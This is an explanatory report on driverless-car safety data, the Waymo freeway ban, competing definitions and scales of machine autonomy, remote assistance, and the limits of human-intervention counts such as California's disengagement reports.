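The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. This reduction is smaller probably partly because a driverless car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. They had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 predicted, and that difference is too small to rule out chance.

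Some differences in driving conditions remain. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. It also can't build a benchmark from attentive, sober drivers like the one it models in simulation, because nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive and sober.

### The Insurance Institute's comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

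Crash records for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because companies and people report different things. People generally have to report only crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

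One of two ways to correct for this is to raise the human crash rate. Waymo does this for injury crashes, using an estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without the correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although it expects that people under-report those somewhat too, which would make those comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

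Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the company crash count. They merged 1,692 reports into 977 incidents, because several firms often reported the same crash. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, that weren't really crashes, or in which a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its door. An airbag deployment always counted as a yes, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

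Only 22% of the incidents passed. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, of which 64 happened with no human driver, over almost 50 million miles. For the same places and years, Collision Repair Mag gives 900,509 human crashes over about 222 billion miles. The rates follow directly:

- Waymo: 64/50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles
- People: 900,509/222,000 = 4.06 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate is 68% lower. The human crash count is so large that its chance variation is negligible, so almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's count of 64. The approximate interval for that count is 64 ± 15.7, or 48 to 80 crashes. This gives a rate of 0.97 to 1.59 per million miles, a reduction of 61% to 76%. The entire range is well below the human rate, so the result supports superiority for police-reportable crashes.

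This interval accounts for chance but not for errors in judging which crashes were reportable. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to the same kind of reports and judged 26.8% reportable or possibly reportable, against 21.6% for the IIHS researchers on a comparable set. If the researchers' count of 64 reportable crashes rose in the same proportion, it would be about 79, and the reduction would be 61%. To match the human rate, Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes, more than three times as many as the researchers found. It seems unlikely that they missed that many, although they had only the companies' descriptions. In Jang's data, the description often left out a fact that the company had entered elsewhere on the form, such as an airbag deployment.

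The results vary widely by city. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate is 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result can be set aside because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. People would have about two crashes in that distance at the overall human rate, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

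The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles there in 2024 alone. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, but the two studies count different outcomes and adjust for location differently. The IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most and where people crash more often. The IIHS method therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, but it is unclear how much of the gap between the studies this explains.

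### Empty cars, company data and missing mileage

Critics of the injury figures point out that many driverless cars have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, compared with 3% of crashes with a test driver. Among crashes serious enough to compare with police data, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with people in them are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

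That is a large share of the gap in how often a crash injures someone, but it doesn't remove the gap in injury crashes per mile. As a rough check, suppose every Waymo had been occupied and its crashes had injured people as often as those of the occupied cars in Jang's study. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 injury crashes per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo's better reply is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%.

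Comparing airbag deployments doesn't account for the extra miles that driverless cars travel empty. A private car seldom travels empty, but a driverless taxi does so on the way to its next passenger. If a Waymo had to drive two miles to replace each mile of human driving, an 82% lower injury-crash rate per mile would mean only 64% fewer injury crashes for the same amount of travel. The adjustment would be smaller if the Waymo replaced a human-driven taxi, which also drives some miles without passengers.

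A second criticism is that Waymo designed the benchmark that its cars beat. Waymo has published the crash identifiers, mileage and human data, so others can redo the calculation. The IIHS used its own human benchmark and its own reading of the crashes and found 81% fewer injury crashes, which answers much of the criticism. But both studies rely on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of the crashes.

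These descriptions can influence the result. Jang used a language model to identify which vehicle hit the other. The model was instructed to ignore fault, but it identified the driverless car in only 7 of the 26 cases where the recorded damage pointed to it. Jang concluded that the companies' framing had influenced the model, so he used the structured data for that question instead. It is unknown whether the IIHS researchers were influenced in the same way.

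The choice of human group is also debatable. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including those in old cars with worse brakes. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, still under peer review at the time, that used drivers of recent models as a second benchmark. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for those with newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made this comparison with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but it had only about one million driverless miles from Waymo, and Waymo says that good public data on such drivers still don't exist.

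The most serious gap is the lack of mileage data for the other companies. The IIHS judged 50 crashes by Cruise, 10 by Zoox and 10 by other firms to be police-reportable, but it couldn't calculate crash rates because the firms publish little or no mileage. No federal rule requires them to report it. Zoox's ten crashes could therefore mean that its cars are very safe or that they drove very little.

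Jang avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data, instead of the rate. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars strike another vehicle about an eighth as often as they are struck, whereas human-driven cars do both equally often. Without Waymo the ratio is similar, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.45 because so few crashes remain. Even a precise ratio couldn't show that the other firms' cars are safe, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix. The good results therefore apply to Waymo and not to driverless cars in general.

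### Why California banned Waymo from its freeways

The safety figures also come from surface streets. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A Waymo engineer noted that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds, and that construction and police activity can differ from that on city streets.

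On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into Bay Area freeway lanes closed for construction (Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service and in June recalled about 3,800 vehicles. The recall report described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). After a software update, the cars started returning to freeways at the end of July.

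On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson said the cars' repeated entry into zones with workers and equipment made the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

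Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended driverless freeway rides throughout the United States, including in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its service on surface streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The California ban has no end date, and the DMV will lift it when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Neither the ban nor Waymo's national suspension had ended by 18 November.

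These findings don't contradict the crash studies, because both exclude freeways. Even if the studies had included them, the hazard would have had little effect on the results, since driving into a closed lane without hitting anyone isn't a crash. A few collisions might not have changed the results noticeably either. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles on ordinary roads, where people have four. Over 100 million miles, it has about 100 crashes. If it also drives 10,000 miles through work zones and crashes once every thousand miles there, it has 10 more. Its overall rate is then 1.1 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate, although it crashes a thousand times as often per mile in work zones as elsewhere.

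The May incident also casts some doubt on the intervals, which assume that crashes are independent. All the cars in a fleet can share a software fault, and seven of them made the same mistake on the same day. If the 64 crashes in the IIHS study had been 16 unrelated groups of four, the interval would be twice as wide, and the reduction could be anywhere from 53% to 84%. There is no sign that those crashes were grouped this way, and even the wider interval lies below the human rate. But past crash counts are a poor guide to the risk of a future fault in thousands of cars at once.

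We can't say whether Waymo is worse than people in work zones without knowing how often people drive into closed lanes. The DMV acted on the repeated incursions without making that comparison. That seems reasonable when the same failure has come back after a company tried to fix it, and construction workers are standing in the road.

Waymo could show that its next fix works without driving hundreds of millions of miles, because the zero-failure rule applies to encounters as well as miles. It would need about 3,000 encounters with closed work zones, with the car entering none of them, to show with 95% confidence that the car enters fewer than one in a thousand. Waymo could collect some of these encounters on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, provided it counts as an entry every case in which the car would have driven in if the specialist had not stopped it.

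## What counts as autonomy when people still help

Suppose a regulator bans a company's driverless cars from freeways. The cars can still drive on freeways as well as they did before, but they no longer have permission to. The ban has made them "less autonomous" in one sense of the word, but not in two others.

### Independence, self-direction and permission

People use "autonomy" to mean working without help, choosing what to do, or having permission to act. For a machine, the three can be defined as follows:

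- *Independence* is the share of tasks, within stated operating conditions, that the machine can complete with no human help during the task. It equals 1 − *p*, so the picking robot, which would fail 50 picks in 1,000, has an independence of 0.95.
- *Self-direction* is the range of decisions that the machine makes and a person does not. If the warehouse tells the robot to take item 4417 from bin 12, the robot chooses only its grip and the path of its arm. If the warehouse tells it to get the day's orders out by six, it also chooses what to pick and in what sequence.
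- *Permission* is the set of actions that the machine may take without a person's approval. People grant it and can take it back.

Each can change while the others stay the same. If the warehouse makes the woman press a button before every pick, the robot loses its permission to act alone, but it could still complete 95% of picks unaided. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools such as a web browser. The paper treats autonomy as something developers choose, separately from what the agent can do, so an agent that does well on tests still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A program that can only use a calculator may run all day unwatched, and so have more autonomy than one with many tools that keeps stopping to check with its user.

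So far, autonomous systems have mostly decided how to reach a goal, not which goal to pursue. ISO/SAE point out that even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands and so don't govern themselves. A driverless taxi, for example, chooses its lane on the way to a destination the passenger has set.

Definitions of autonomy often mix the three meanings. According to ISO/SAE, researchers have long called a system autonomous if it has the "ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently", which covers all three. AI companies emphasise different meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is mostly about independence. Anthropic's definition is closer to self-direction, since it describes systems in which language models "dynamically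 direct their own processes and tool usage".

### The main scales

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded levels of automation back to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In its best-known version, the levels are roughly these:

1. The human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
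3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer acts and ignores the human.

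From level 5 upwards, the scale mainly measures permission. It doesn't measure how often the computer is right, so a program that acts without approval and is usually wrong can be at level 10.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. With a program that marks suspicious areas on breast scans, the analysis is highly automated, but doctors still decide whether to do a biopsy, and they perform it.

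The levels of driving automation in ISO/SAE J3016 depend on who drives and who must perform the fallback, which is the response if the system fails or leaves its operating conditions.

| Level | Who drives | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | The human |
| 1 | The human, while the system steers or controls speed | The human, who must keep watching |
| 2 | The human, while the system steers and controls speed | The human, who must keep watching |
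| 3 | The system, within its operating conditions | A human, when the system requests it or the car has an obvious fault |
| 4 | The system, within its operating conditions | The system, for example by pulling onto the shoulder |
| 5 | The system, anywhere a typical person could drive | The system |

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and ISO/SAE say that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. A car designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver must watch it and step in, so the level doesn't measure how independently the car has been observed to drive.

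Yang and colleagues proposed similar levels for surgical robots in *Medical robotics* (2017), also from 0 to 5. A da Vinci robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements is at Level 0. At Level 2 the robot carries out a task the surgeon hands over. At Level 3 it also plans the task, but a person selects or approves the plan. At Level 4 it makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises. STAR, the bowel-sewing robot, fits Level 3 because a person chose or approved its sewing plan. In a Level 3 car, the human approves nothing in advance but must be ready to take over.

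*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a framework, sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that scores a machine on the complexity of its task and the difficulty of its environment as well as its independence from people. The paper gives the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash but which few engineers would call highly autonomous.

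ALFUS includes a suggested formula for the difficulty of an environment, which divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would achieve its aim. In an open field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If only two of eight possible moves work, it is 4, and if none does, it is infinite. Huang and colleagues add a separate rating for how tight the solution is, because a wide bridge and a narrow one may have the same ratio even though the narrow one is much harder to cross.

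They also consider averaging the three scores into one index, but think this is probably too simple. A washing machine might score 10 for independence and 1 each for task and environment, while a remote-controlled robot searching a collapsed building might score 1 for independence, 5 for task and 6 for environment. Both would average 4, though they have little in common.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example is an agent asked to help explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the research while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, takes on some of the tasks and can take over at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's work but may have no way to take control. An approver only gives or refuses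 the go-ahead for risky steps, and an observer can only monitor. The agent's model, tools and abilities are the same at every level, so the scale measures how much user involvement the developers designed in.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases its five levels even more explicitly on permission. They depend on whether the AI has authority to carry out tasks, divide them into smaller ones, start them, and change how it and the humans work together.

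### One robot, several scores

The picking robot with the woman standing beside it gets very different scores on these scales. J3016 covers only driving, so the robot's J3016 level is by analogy.

| Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 of 10 | The robot picks without approval, and she can see each result |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High on all four functions | The robot finds the item, identifies it, chooses a grip and picks it up |
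| J3016 | Level 2 of 5 | She has to notice failures herself, without an alert |
| ALFUS, human time as a share of working time | 6% or 100% | She steps in for half an hour of an eight-hour shift, but watches for all of it |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 2 or Level 5 of 5 | She can take over at any time, like a collaborator, but the robot never consults her |

The ALFUS score depends on whether watching counts as interaction. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing interaction time into parts, including time spent monitoring, but don't settle the question. A vendor could therefore truthfully report the 6% and a union representative the 100%.

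The scores differ because the scales measure different things. The robot scores high on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it is allowed to do a lot on its own, but low on J3016 because it can't detect its own failures. Someone who hears only that the robot has "level 7 autonomy" could easily conclude that it needs no supervisor.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. The Board argued that levels focus designers on the computer instead of on how the computer and its supervisor achieve a result together. A single level also can't describe a system that needs different amounts of autonomy for different functions or stages of a mission. For example, a drone might hold its altitude unaided for hours while one person chooses its route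 and another studies its pictures.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues more broadly that autonomy can't be a single scale, because a machine can be very self-sufficient but not very self-directed, or the reverse. These terms roughly match independence and self-direction as defined above. The paper also calls "autonomous system" a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform every task competently in every situation, while even a very simple machine can appear autonomous if its task is narrow enough. On this view, autonomy describes how a machine performs a particular function in a particular situation, so calling a car autonomous is meaningful only if the claim names both, as in "this car changes lanes without help on dry freeways."

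The picking robot's independence of 0.95 is an average of 0.98 on easy items and 0.92 on awkward ones, so it changes with the mix of items. The ALFUS group ran into the same difficulty when its members discussed whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot if both work without human help. Huang and colleagues left that question open. They also left open whether a large ground robot scores higher because it can cross wide ditches or lower because it can't fit on narrow bridges.

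The criticism is weaker against J3016, which assigns levels to features rather than cars. According to ISO/SAE, one car could have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Each feature's level applies only under particular operating conditions. The standard also treats the levels as categories rather than a ranking, so Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. Most people who talk about "a Level 4 car" misuse the standard by ignoring these distinctions.

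### Why law and procurement still use them

Lawmakers need categories because they have to specify whether the person in the driver's seat may sleep. J3016 gives them a usable boundary between Level 3, where that person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the system handles the fallback itself. One of the standard's stated purposes is to help define the scope of laws and regulations. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites J3016 as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation, and uses Feng and colleagues' levels in the same way for AI agents, with stricter controls at higher levels.

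Shared categories also help engineers. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with giving the field common terms for its technical work, and later with recognising the human roles in automated driving.

Some buyers want a single number for a system's autonomy. *Autonomy Measures for Robots* (Huang, Messina and colleagues, 2004) describes an army general who may want only a score from 1 to 10 before deploying scout vehicles, while test engineers need to know which environments and missions the vehicles can handle.

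The legal defence is stronger than this one, because duties do come in categories, and a person either must watch the road or need not. A general who learns that a scout vehicle scores 7 still doesn't know whether it can cross a stream or find its way back without a radio link, and would probably decide whether to send it based on those facts.

J3016 levels are a problem even for law, because manufacturers assign them. If a law imposes duties according to level, a company can influence its own duties by the level it declares. One possible remedy is what Feng and colleagues call autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to describe how an agent behaves. A similar certificate for cars would have to rest on observed driving, because the design alone doesn't show whether the car can do what its manufacturer intended.

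### Remote assistance and remote driving

A driverless taxi has no supervisor on board, but people elsewhere often help it. ISO/SAE define remote assistance as information or advice that a person sends to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it can't manage. In one of their examples, a car stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on, but the automated system still does all the driving.

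In remote driving, a person at a distance brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. The standard does not count this as automation, because a human is driving.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. These are five of the companies' answers:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's requests, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle | The car |
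| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and give guidance on request | The car |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | The truck |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve ones that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | The car, which can reject or delay what staff suggest |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, move it slightly forwards or back, and drive it as a last resort | The staff, while they are driving |

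The first hard case for the definitions is a car that requests advice and may reject it. Waymo's *Advice not control* describes the company's cars this way and rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish while Waymo's staff only answer requests. In one example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route.

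A car that can overrule its human advisers has a great deal of permission, and it has a great deal of self-direction even if a person occasionally supplies a fact or a path. Its independence depends on what would have happened if nobody had replied to its requests for help. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, and that they sometimes ask for help when they could confidently proceed. In those cases the help isn't needed. But if a car would have waited at a construction site until someone sent it a path, it would not have completed the trip on its own, even if it waited safely.

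Companies' claims that their vehicles don't need remote staff are mostly about safety. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that a truck that gets no answer from remote staff would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This protects other drivers but leaves the freight undelivered, so a vehicle can be fully independent in avoiding harm but much less independent in completing its trip.

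This ambiguity explains much of the argument about whether robotaxis are "really" autonomous. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. None of the seven companies would disclose how often it happens. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, similarly told Wired that if people knew how often assistants interact with the cars, they would see "how far away truly autonomous vehicles are". Markey's office and Cummings are talking about independence, whereas Waymo calls its cars "fully autonomous" because the software makes the driving decisions, so both sides could be right.

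Being able to reject advice also helps only if the car can recognise bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car was allowed to reject that advice.

Tesla's robotaxis are a harder case because remote staff may drive them. Tesla's letter to Markey says staff can take control only after trying everything else and only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

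The car's J3016 level depends on whether it needs staff to use this power to get it to safety. ISO/SAE give the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself at the roadside after a fault, before a remote driver brings it home. It stays at Level 4 because it reached safety by itself. If it relied on the remote driver for that, even occasionally, it would be at Level 3. Tesla's speed limits suggest that its staff mostly retrieve cars that have already stopped. But a car stuck in a live traffic lane isn't obviously safe, so to be at Level 4, Teslas would have to get out of such places without depending on staff.

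While a person drives, the car has no autonomy in any of the three senses, and the outcome is a result of the supervised system. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which relays a report by Electrek, lists collisions with a construction barrier at 9 mph and a parked SUV at 0.4 mph, among others. Blaming the driving software for a person's steering would be unfair, but leaving these crashes out of the service's record would also be misleading, since staff drive only when the software can't continue. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was also behind the wheel in the two earliest crashes, so each car had a supervisor on board as well as a remote one.

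Assistance can come close to remote driving. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. A person using it on a public road would decide when the car moves and in which direction. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training and had never used remote driving.

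### A talkative robot and a silent program

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines and talks to people all day. It greets nurses, announces that it is about to turn a corner and tells the pharmacy when it will be back, but nobody ever has to correct it. Measures in ALFUS would give this robot conflicting ratings. Huang and colleagues give the highest marks for communication to a machine that identifies the right people and negotiates with them, but they also mark a machine down for the share of its working time that people spend interacting with it. ISO/SAE would call a vehicle "cooperative" instead of autonomous if it depended on outsiders for important functions.

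The definition of independence gives a clearer answer, because independence depends on what the robot would do if everyone ignored it. If it would still deliver the medicines, the conversation doesn't count as help, and its independence is 1. If it needs a nurse, even a silent one, to hold the lift door on one delivery in five, its independence is 0.8.

A program that never asks for help can score slightly higher for independence than one that does, even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose one program files all of a company's 1,000 invoices without help and puts 30 in the wrong account. Another files 950, gets 2 of them wrong, and refers the other 50 to a clerk. The first files 970 invoices correctly without help and the second files 948, so their independence scores are 0.97 and about 0.95. The first program also has more permission to act alone.

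Most companies would still prefer the program that asks, because it leaves 2 unreported errors instead of 30. Reported and unreported failures count equally against independence, so a buyer also needs to know what share of its failures the machine reports. That share is 50 out of 52 for the program that asks and 0 out of 30 for the silent one. A log of human help would make the silent program look better, because it would show 50 entries for the program that asks and none for the one that misfiled 30 invoices.

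## What a count of human interventions does and does not show

Any count of interventions can make a worse system look better, because it also depends on how often people step in needlessly or miss a failure. Companies and regulators use such counts anyway, mainly because they are easy to collect. A car's computer can record each time automated driving switches off, but it doesn't record mistakes that nobody notices.

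### Who steps in, and why

A test driver can intervene by braking for a pedestrian, or the car can start an intervention by requesting help or handing back control. The car may do so for a bad reason. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that shut down its automated driving in October 2021. Its software had apparently misread a harmless rounding error as a sign that the car was not where it should be. The car hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. Anyone who grabbed the wheel in time would have prevented the crash, but that intervention would have been needed only because of the shutdown.

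People step in for several reasons. A supervisor may intervene because the machine is failing or because they suspect it is about to. A test driver may switch the system off for convenience, for example to park at the end of a shift. Someone teaching a robot may correct a movement that would have worked, so that the robot learns a better one.

The reason for an intervention doesn't show whether it was needed. A driver who takes over out of nervousness may prevent a collision, and a system may make a real mistake that doesn't need a person to correct it. The gallbladder robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, so an impatient supervisor could have intervened about six times without any of those interventions being necessary.

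### How two very different machines get the same count

The usual measures divide interventions by hours, miles or tasks, or invert the ratio to give the mean time or distance between them. The warehouse's 59 interventions in an eight-hour shift of 1,000 picks amount to 7.4 an hour, 5.9 per 100 picks, or one every 8.1 minutes. If the warehouse speeds the robot up to 150 picks an hour and nothing else changes, interventions rise to 8.9 an hour but stay at 5.9 per 100 picks. Counting by the mile makes a car's performance look better on fast roads. A car that needs help every two hours covers 120 miles between interventions on a freeway at 60 mph, but only 30 miles in a city at 15 mph.

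Whichever measure a company chooses, the number of interventions depends on the three shares defined for the picking robot. Suppose the supervisor steps in at most once per task. The machine would fail a share *p* of the tasks, and she catches a share *d* of those failures, which gives *p* × *d*. The machine would succeed in the remaining 1 − *p*, and she interrupts a share *f* of those, which gives (1 − *p*) × *f*. No task can be in both groups, so

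share of tasks with an intervention = *p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

For the warehouse this is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059, which matches the 59 interventions in 1,000 picks.

The formula has three unknowns and the log supplies one number, so very different systems can produce the same log. Here are two of them over 10,000 tasks:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *d*, *f* | 1%, 90%, 0.1% | 2%, 40%, 0.2% |
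| Tasks the machine alone would fail | 100 | 200 |
| Failures the supervisor catches | 90 | 80 |
| Good runs she interrupts | 10 | 20 |
| Interventions | 100 | 100 |
| Uncaught failures | 10 | 120 |

The second machine fails twice as often as the first, and its supervisor misses most of its failures, so twelve times as many go uncaught. The number of interventions does not show this difference.

A falling count is just as hard to interpret. If the first system's supervisor becomes less attentive and *d* drops from 90% to 40%, interventions fall from 100 to 50. The company could then report that its system needs half as much help, even though uncaught failures have risen from 10 to 60.

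The count also becomes less informative as the machine improves. Suppose *p* falls to 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000 tasks, while *d* is 90% and *f* is still 0.1%. In 10,000 tasks, the supervisor then intervenes about 11 times, and about 10 of those interventions are unnecessary. A perfect machine would still get about 10, so at this stage the count mostly measures how cautious the supervisor is.

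### Working out whether an intervention was needed

Testing whether an intervention was needed means finding out what would have happened if the person had done nothing.

For cars, engineers can replay an intervention in simulation by loading the recorded scene, leaving out the driver's action and letting the software continue. Waymo used this method in its 2020 safety report, which listed simulated collisions as well as real ones. But the recording stops being valid as soon as the simulated car behaves differently from the real one. If the test driver braked and a cyclist then rode across, the engineers have to guess what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept going. The company testing the car usually builds the model of how cyclists behave, and a model in which they swerve promptly will make many interventions look unneeded.

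A panel of experts can instead watch the recording and vote, much as the IIHS researchers did when they judged which crashes people would have reported. This method needs no simulator and also works for surgery and warehouses. But the experts still have to imagine what the machine would have done next. Knowing that someone stepped in probably makes the situation look more dangerous to them, and a company's own experts have an interest in the answer.

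The most direct test is to let the robot continue when a failure would be safe. The warehouse could ask the woman to note when she would have stepped in, leave the robot alone, and check the box afterwards. If she flags 59 picks and 40 of those boxes turn out wrong, 19 interventions would have been unnecessary. Of the three methods, only this one measures the outcome instead of estimating it. But it is limited to failures that do little harm, so it can't test whether a car would have stopped for a pedestrian. People may also flag a pick more readily than they would interrupt it, since making a note takes almost no effort.

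All these tests start from an intervention, so they can't find a failure that the supervisor missed. Inspectors can find those only by checking tasks in which nobody intervened. Each of the two systems above had about 9,900 such tasks. If inspectors check a random 1,000 from each, they should find about one failure in the first system and 12 in the second. Allowing for chance, those results would imply at most about 55 missed failures among all 9,900 tasks in the first system and between 61 and 207 in the second. A modest inspection would therefore distinguish two systems that the intervention count could not. The same check for cars is much more expensive, because people have to watch long stretches of uneventful driving.

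### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public count of interventions came from California. From 2014, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year. According to the California State Assembly, a disengagement meant that automated driving switched off because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. A similar definition applied to driverless test cars. Companies also reported how many miles they drove in autonomous mode, and the circumstances and cause of each disengagement.

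The final set of reports covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The rule also exempted cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, so the count did not cover paid rides.

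Journalists and campaigners compared the companies anyway. An article from The Verge, copied in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, gave Waymo's rate for 2019 as 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Cruise's as 0.082. These rates put Waymo first, but they come from only about 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise. Allowing for chance variation, the ranges are roughly 0.06 to 0.09 for Waymo and 0.06 to 0.10 for Cruise. Because these overlap so much, the ranking would have meant little even if the two companies had driven the same streets with equally cautious drivers.

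Some differences are too large to be chance. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the robotaxi developer Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in the 2025 reports, or one every 646 miles. The group took this as a bad sign for the taxi service Nuro plans with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. It may be, but it could also mean that Nuro was testing new software on difficult streets, or had told its drivers to take over at the first doubt. Which explanation is right can't be told from the total.

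The companies disliked the disengagement reports for years. Waymo said in 2020 that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, and Cruise disputed that it showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but the way the metric is calculated supports their criticism. A company with cautious drivers gets a worse figure than one whose drivers wait longer before taking over, so a company could improve its rank by telling its drivers to wait.

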